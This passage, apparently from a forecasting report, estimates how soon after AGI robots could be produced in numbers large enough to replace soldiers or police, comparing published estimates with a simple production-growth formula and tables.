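In the United States, police would probably be automated years after the army, which has one budget and one commander-in-chief. The country's police work for about 18,000 separate agencies, most of which answer to a city, county or state. The federal government can offer these agencies money for robots but can't simply order them to buy any. Each agency would also have to satisfy local politicians, courts, insurers and police unions. A single wrongful death could lead a city to withdraw its robots, as the reaction in San Francisco suggests.

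The need for dexterity would add to the delay. Making an arrest takes the kind of hands that Brooks doesn't expect robots to have within the next ten years, as well as quick judgement about how much force is safe. An army can avoid the problem by choosing machines without hands, but those could do only some police work.

China has fewer of these obstacles. One national ministry oversees its police, courts rarely overrule them, and robots already do simple jobs on the streets. Giving these robots new tasks through software would be quicker than introducing robots to a force that had none. China's army also has reason to hurry because it faces a strong military rival, so the army and police could well automate at about the same pace.

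Police could be automated before the army in a state that has more to fear from its own people than from a foreign army. A small autocracy with no serious foreign enemy gains little from robot infantry but a lot from machines that watch the streets and never side with protesters. It would probably have to import them. AiMOGA, a Chinese robot maker, sees a market for police robots in places such as the Middle East, where traffic officers work in extreme heat. One of its executives told Reuters that exporting them would be more complicated than exporting a car, because they have to work with local police computer systems, obtain certificates and comply with data-protection rules. AGI should be good at making the robots work with police computer systems, but the other two requirements are not technical problems.

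Police work may be automated in two stages, many years apart. Traffic duty, patrols and surveillance need wheels, cameras and moderately good software, and China has begun to automate them without AGI. Arrests, searches and custody need a robot that is safe at close quarters. A government that had automated only the first group of tasks would need fewer officers and could send the rest wherever cameras showed trouble, but it would still depend on them to arrest and detain people.

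Few of the published estimates cover police. Among the scenarios, only Rudolf's gives a date for police machines, and those are surveillance drones in the mid-2030s, not robots that make arrests. Binder writes about rulers who need fewer soldiers but doesn't mention police. Todd, like Denain and Rivière, estimates production without dividing it between armies, police and businesses.

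## How much each assumption moves the date

The published estimates disagree about how many robots the world will be making when AGI arrives, how fast output can grow, and how many robots are enough for an army or police force. A simple formula combines these three quantities and shows how far each one moves the date. The formula and its dates are this report's own illustration, not a published forecast.

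### The first million robots

Suppose factories start out making *P* robots a year and their output doubles every *D* years. If no robots wear out, the number of years until *S* of them exist is

*t* = *D* × log₂(1 + *S* × ln 2 / (*P* × *D*))

For example, if output starts at 200,000 a year and doubles every year, factories make about 289,000 robots in the first year, because output rises during the year, and 577,000 in the second. The remaining 134,000 of the first million take another two months, so the wait is 2.2 years. The logarithm in the formula gives the number of doublings, and *D* converts them into years.

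The table gives the years needed to make a million robots.

| Robots a year at the start | Output doubles every six months | Every year | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64,000 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 200,000 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.9 |

The top row is Denain and Rivière's estimate of humanoid output in 2025, and the bottom row is roughly what they expect by the end of 2027. The middle row is the pace of the third quarter of 2026, for which DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) counts 16,000 humanoids.

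The doubling time matters much more when output starts low. Lengthening it from six months to two years adds 1.4 years in the bottom row and nearly six years in the top one. Two forecasters who agree about growth can therefore differ by years if they assume different starting output.

When the target is far off, a tenfold change in starting output moves the date by about 3.3 doubling times, because a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. If output doubles every year, starting from 1,600 robots a year instead of 16,000 delays the date by 3.3 years. The effect is smaller when the target is close. Starting from two million a year instead of 200,000 brings the date forward by only 1.7 years, because the target was only 2.2 years away at the lower starting output.

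### Whose output counts

Market researchers disagree about current humanoid output, but not by enough to move the date much. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports that IDC counted nearly 25,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. Counterpoint Research's count was lower and had grown nearly fourfold. Output doubles about every five months at IDC's growth rate and about every six at Counterpoint's. Starting from 64,000 a year, that difference moves the first million by only three months.

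Which country's output a forecaster counts matters much more. Chinese companies made over 97% of the 19,100 humanoids in the six-month count that TechNode reported, which leaves fewer than 600 for everyone else. IDC's count leaves more than 5,000 outside China, but it seems to refer to where the robots were sold, not where they were made. Starting from fewer than 1,200 a year, the rest of the world would need more than nine years to make a million, even if output doubled every year.

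That figure is probably too high for the United States, because shipment counts leave out most of Tesla's robots. Tesla was making 15,000 or more a year by August 2026, and starting from that rate cuts the wait to 5.6 years. Counting robots made instead of robots shipped therefore shortens an American forecast by more than three years.

### Parts ceilings and worn-out robots

A shortage of parts can stop production from doubling. If output started at 200,000 humanoids a year and doubled every year, after 16 months it would reach Denain and Rivière's gearbox ceiling of 500,000 a year and then stay flat. The first million would take 2.5 years, compared with 2.2 without the ceiling, but ten million would take about 20 years, compared with 5.2.

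A ceiling that low is unlikely to last 20 years. If it started at 500,000 robots a year and doubled every two years, about the slowest growth that Denain and Rivière expect, building ten million robots would take just over six years. A forecaster therefore learns much less from the present supply of gearboxes than from how quickly their makers can expand.

Limited gearbox supply could delay even the first million robots if they had more complex hands. If each humanoid had Optimus-style hands, current gearbox supply might support 107,000 a year, and at that rate a million would take more than nine years. A military that accepted simple grippers would avoid most of this delay.

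The formula also assumes that robots never wear out. If output starts at 200,000 a year and doubles every year, it takes 2.2 years to reach a million working robots. A lifetime of three years doesn't change that, because the first robots are still working when the millionth is built. A lifetime of one year lengthens the wait to 2.8 years, and a lifetime of one month would lengthen it to 5.9.

Short lifetimes limit the number of working robots more when output can't grow. A country that makes 500,000 robots a year needs them to last at least two years to have a million working, and 20 years to have ten million. Repairs would help, though they take labour. In *Once robots can do physical jobs*, a discussion of Todd's estimate, a reader calculated that a car driven 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the average car's maintenance. Todd accepted that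 his hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula covers the time from when robots are good enough and factories are ready to expand until the last robot leaves the factory. The stages before and after can take longer than the growth itself.

Any delay before robots are good enough lengthens the lag by the same amount, unless manufacturers expand in the meantime. Binder expects almost no such delay after AGI. Brooks's forecast for dexterous humanoids allows for more than ten years, though he made it with current training methods in mind.

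Factory latency, the time it takes to build a new plant, delays the date by somewhat less than its own length because existing plants keep producing robots. If output stayed at 200,000 a year for nine months, about the time it takes to build a new plant in China, and then doubled every year, producing a million robots would take 2.7 years instead of 2.2. With two years of latency, which is common for new plants in the West, it would take 3.6 years.

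Delays also matter more than the share of output invested in Binder's model of the whole economy. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates that if the economy invests half its output, energy production doubles in 2.6 years if new plants start work at once and 5.8 years if each takes a year to start. With a half-year delay, cutting investment from 50% to 30% of output adds only one year to the doubling time. Investing more than about 70% doesn't shorten it further, because the industries that make machinery can't expand any faster.

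Fielding comes last. Replicator delivered its first machines to troops after about nine months, while Ukraine took more than two years to go from early trials of ground robots to widespread use. An army can do some of this work while factories are still expanding, so adding the full fielding time to the production time gives a cautious estimate.

The price of a robot probably matters less than any of these delays. If output rose from 10,000 to a million a year, the price of a $100,000 robot would fall to about $23,000 at the rate of improvement Todd borrows from solar panels. It would fall to $71,000 at the slowest rate he cites for other industries, a 5% drop with each doubling of production. A million robots at $71,000 each would cost $71 billion, which a large state could afford.

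Computing could cost far more than the robots' bodies. *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, from Binder's series, uses the researcher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that a quadrillion operations a second are enough to match a human brain, with a plausible range spanning four orders of magnitude. A modern server with eight AI chips can do about 30 times that, and costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre. Controlling a million robots at once would therefore take about 33,000 servers, costing $14 billion. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, the servers would cost $1.4 trillion, and the supply of chips could delay an army more than the supply of gearboxes.

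### The assumptions in order of effect

The next table starts from output of 200,000 robots a year, doubling every year, which gives a million robots in 2.2 years. Each row changes only one assumption.

| Assumption | Range | Years to the target |
|---|---|---|
| When robots are good enough | At AGI to ten years later | 2.2–12.2 |
| Number of robots needed | 100,000 to ten million | 0.4–5.2 |
| How long a robot lasts | Three years to one month | 2.2–5.9 |
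| Starting output | 200,000 to 16,000 a year | 2.2–5.5 |
| Fielding | None to two years | 2.2–4.2 |
| Factory latency | None to two years | 2.2–3.6 |
| Doubling time | Six months to two years | 1.5–2.9 |
| Supply of parts | No limit to a fixed 500,000 robots a year | 2.2–2.5 |

The doubling time has one of the smallest effects on the date, although it gets more attention than any other quantity in the growth calculations. A million robots is only five years' production at the starting rate, so few doublings are needed. If the target is ten million robots, a fixed limit on parts becomes the assumption with the largest effect, adding about 15 years.

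The order of the rows also depends on the range chosen for each assumption. Few people expect a finished military robot to last only a month, for example, so its lifetime probably matters less than the table suggests. The ten-year range in the top row reflects a real disagreement, which parts lists can't resolve, about whether AGI would solve dexterity.

### The published estimates in common terms

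The estimates look closer together when they share an end point. The next table gives the time each implies for a million robots, assuming steady growth except where an estimate gives a delay. *AI 2027*, Binder and Forethought don't give a starting output, so their rows use Denain and Rivière's 200,000 a year.

| Estimate | Counted from | Robots a year at the start | Doubling time of output | Time to a million robots |
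|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Superintelligence | 200,000 | 2 months | 9 months |
| Binder | Full automation | 200,000 | 7 months | 1.6 years |
| Forethought | Robots that can do people's physical work | 200,000 | 1 year | 2.2 years |
| Todd | Robots that can do many physical jobs | 10,000 | 3.6 months | 2.4 years |
| Denain and Rivière, "clearly achievable" | Demand shock | 200,000 | 6–8 months, after a flat year | 2.4–2.6 years |
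| The growth path Lee accepted | A robot with good enough hardware | 1,000 | 1 year | 9.4 years |

The doubling time for Binder assumes steady growth to his 20 million robots in four years. It is shorter than the year he gives for a whole economy to double, because the number of robots starts near zero. The doubling time for Todd is the one needed to reach a billion robots a year in five years.

Lee and Forethought assume the same doubling time, so the seven-year gap between their estimates comes entirely from the starting output. In Forethought's row, existing manufacturers provide a head start, while the path Cotra proposed to Lee begins with 1,000 robots a year. Choosing between the two estimates therefore requires knowing how much of today's humanoid industry could make the finished robot.

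Lee's published range of 10 to 20 years is also for reaching 100 million to a billion robots. If production started at 200,000 robots a year and doubled every year, reaching those totals would take 8.4 and 11.8 years. Much of the apparent gap between Lee's estimate and the faster ones therefore comes from using different robot totals.

*AI 2027* and Denain and Rivière disagree about how fast output grows. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, the same month as Denain and Rivière's demand shock. Output then rises 60-fold within a year in *AI 2027*, while Denain and Rivière expect manufacturers to spend much of that year building factories. Denain and Rivière assume ordinary managers, whereas *AI 2027* assumes a fivefold speed-up from superintelligence. That difference in assumptions could explain the whole gap.

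Denain and Rivière's uncertainty about output has little effect on when a first army of a million humanoids could exist. Their "clearly achievable" and "plausible" ranges for output at the end of 2030 run from 1.5 million to 10 million humanoids a year. Across that range, the time to build the first million varies only from 2.1 to 2.6 years, because most of the difference in output comes after the first million are built.

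Even forecasts that don't assume AGI reach a million robots fairly soon. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects that shipments will grow by nearly 95% a year and exceed 510,000 in 2030. Growth at that rate from the 18,000 that IDC counted in 2025 would bring the total to about a million by the end of 2030. According to Fortune, Omdia expects yearly shipments to pass a million in the early 2030s, which implies that they would double roughly every year from Omdia's lower count for 2025. Most of these robots would go to businesses, and they may not be good enough to replace a soldier, but factories that can build robots in these numbers would exist.

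### Humanoids, machine tools or drones

The million robots a month in *AI 2027* would be 12 million a year. That is 750 times the number of humanoids made in 2025, or just over nine and a half doublings. The world made 16 million drones that year, so if drones count as robots, production already exceeds the rate in *AI 2027* and there is no production lag.

China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025 and 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed machines built for one purpose, according to MERICS, a German research institute that studies China. At that rate, China would make a million industrial robots in under two years. A forecaster who counts industrial robots could therefore give a date for the first million robots that is years earlier than the date from one who counts only machines that can walk down a street.

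The date also depends on how many people each robot can replace. MERICS reports that humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. If a government needed two robots for each soldier, a force equal to a million soldiers would take 3.0 years instead of 2.2. A robot that could work all week without rest might replace four people, which would cut the wait to about 11 months. Charging, repairs and losses in combat would reduce that advantage.

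### If several assumptions change at once

Changing one assumption at a time can hide the effect of superintelligence, which might improve several of them at once. Suppose robots become good enough three years after AGI, factory latency is two years, output then doubles every year from 200,000 robots, and fielding takes two years. If none of these stages overlap, a force of a million robots would be ready 8.6 years after AGI.

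| Change | Years from AGI |
|---|---|
| None | 8.6 |
| Output doubles every six months | 8.2 |
| Factory latency falls to six months | 7.5 |
| Fielding takes nine months | 7.4 |
| Robots are good enough immediately | 5.6 |
| All four | 2.7 |

If each of the four changes had a 50% chance and they were independent, all four would happen 6% of the time. If they all depended only on whether superintelligence could solve practical engineering problems, all four would happen half the time and none would happen the other half. Very short and very long lags would then be more likely, and intermediate lags less likely, than if the changes were independent.

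These assumptions may well be connected, because the same knowledge could improve the robot, the factory and the supply chain. One of Todd's readers imagined a superintelligence studying two decades of records from companies such as Tesla and Ford, then planning within a week how to convert existing factories. The reader thought that output might reach a rate of a million robots a year six months after superintelligence, and a billion a year within about a year. Even with planning that fast, physical work would take up nearly all of the first six months.

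More radical technology could make most of the formula irrelevant. A commenter on Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* thought it underrated superintelligence by using animal growth to limit how fast robots could multiply, since there is no reason to expect that evolution found the fastest method. Another commenter suggested that engineered organisms could build the first factories and mines. Today's robot output and gearbox supply would then hardly matter, but neither commenter calculated how long developing such organisms would take.

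Some assumptions trade off against each other, however. A more dexterous robot may need more gearboxes, which lowers the limit on output, and a manufacturer that cuts testing to save a year may sell robots that wear out sooner.

Earlier superintelligence would also lengthen the lag, because the robot industry would have had less time to grow. If superintelligence arrived at the end of 2027, the industry would be making about 200,000 humanoids a year, and building a million more would take 2.2 years if output doubled every year. If it arrived at the end of 2030 and IDC's forecast was right, the industry would be making about 510,000 a year, and building a million more would take 1.2 years at the same growth rate. The later start would shorten the lag by a year, but the robots would arrive two years later.
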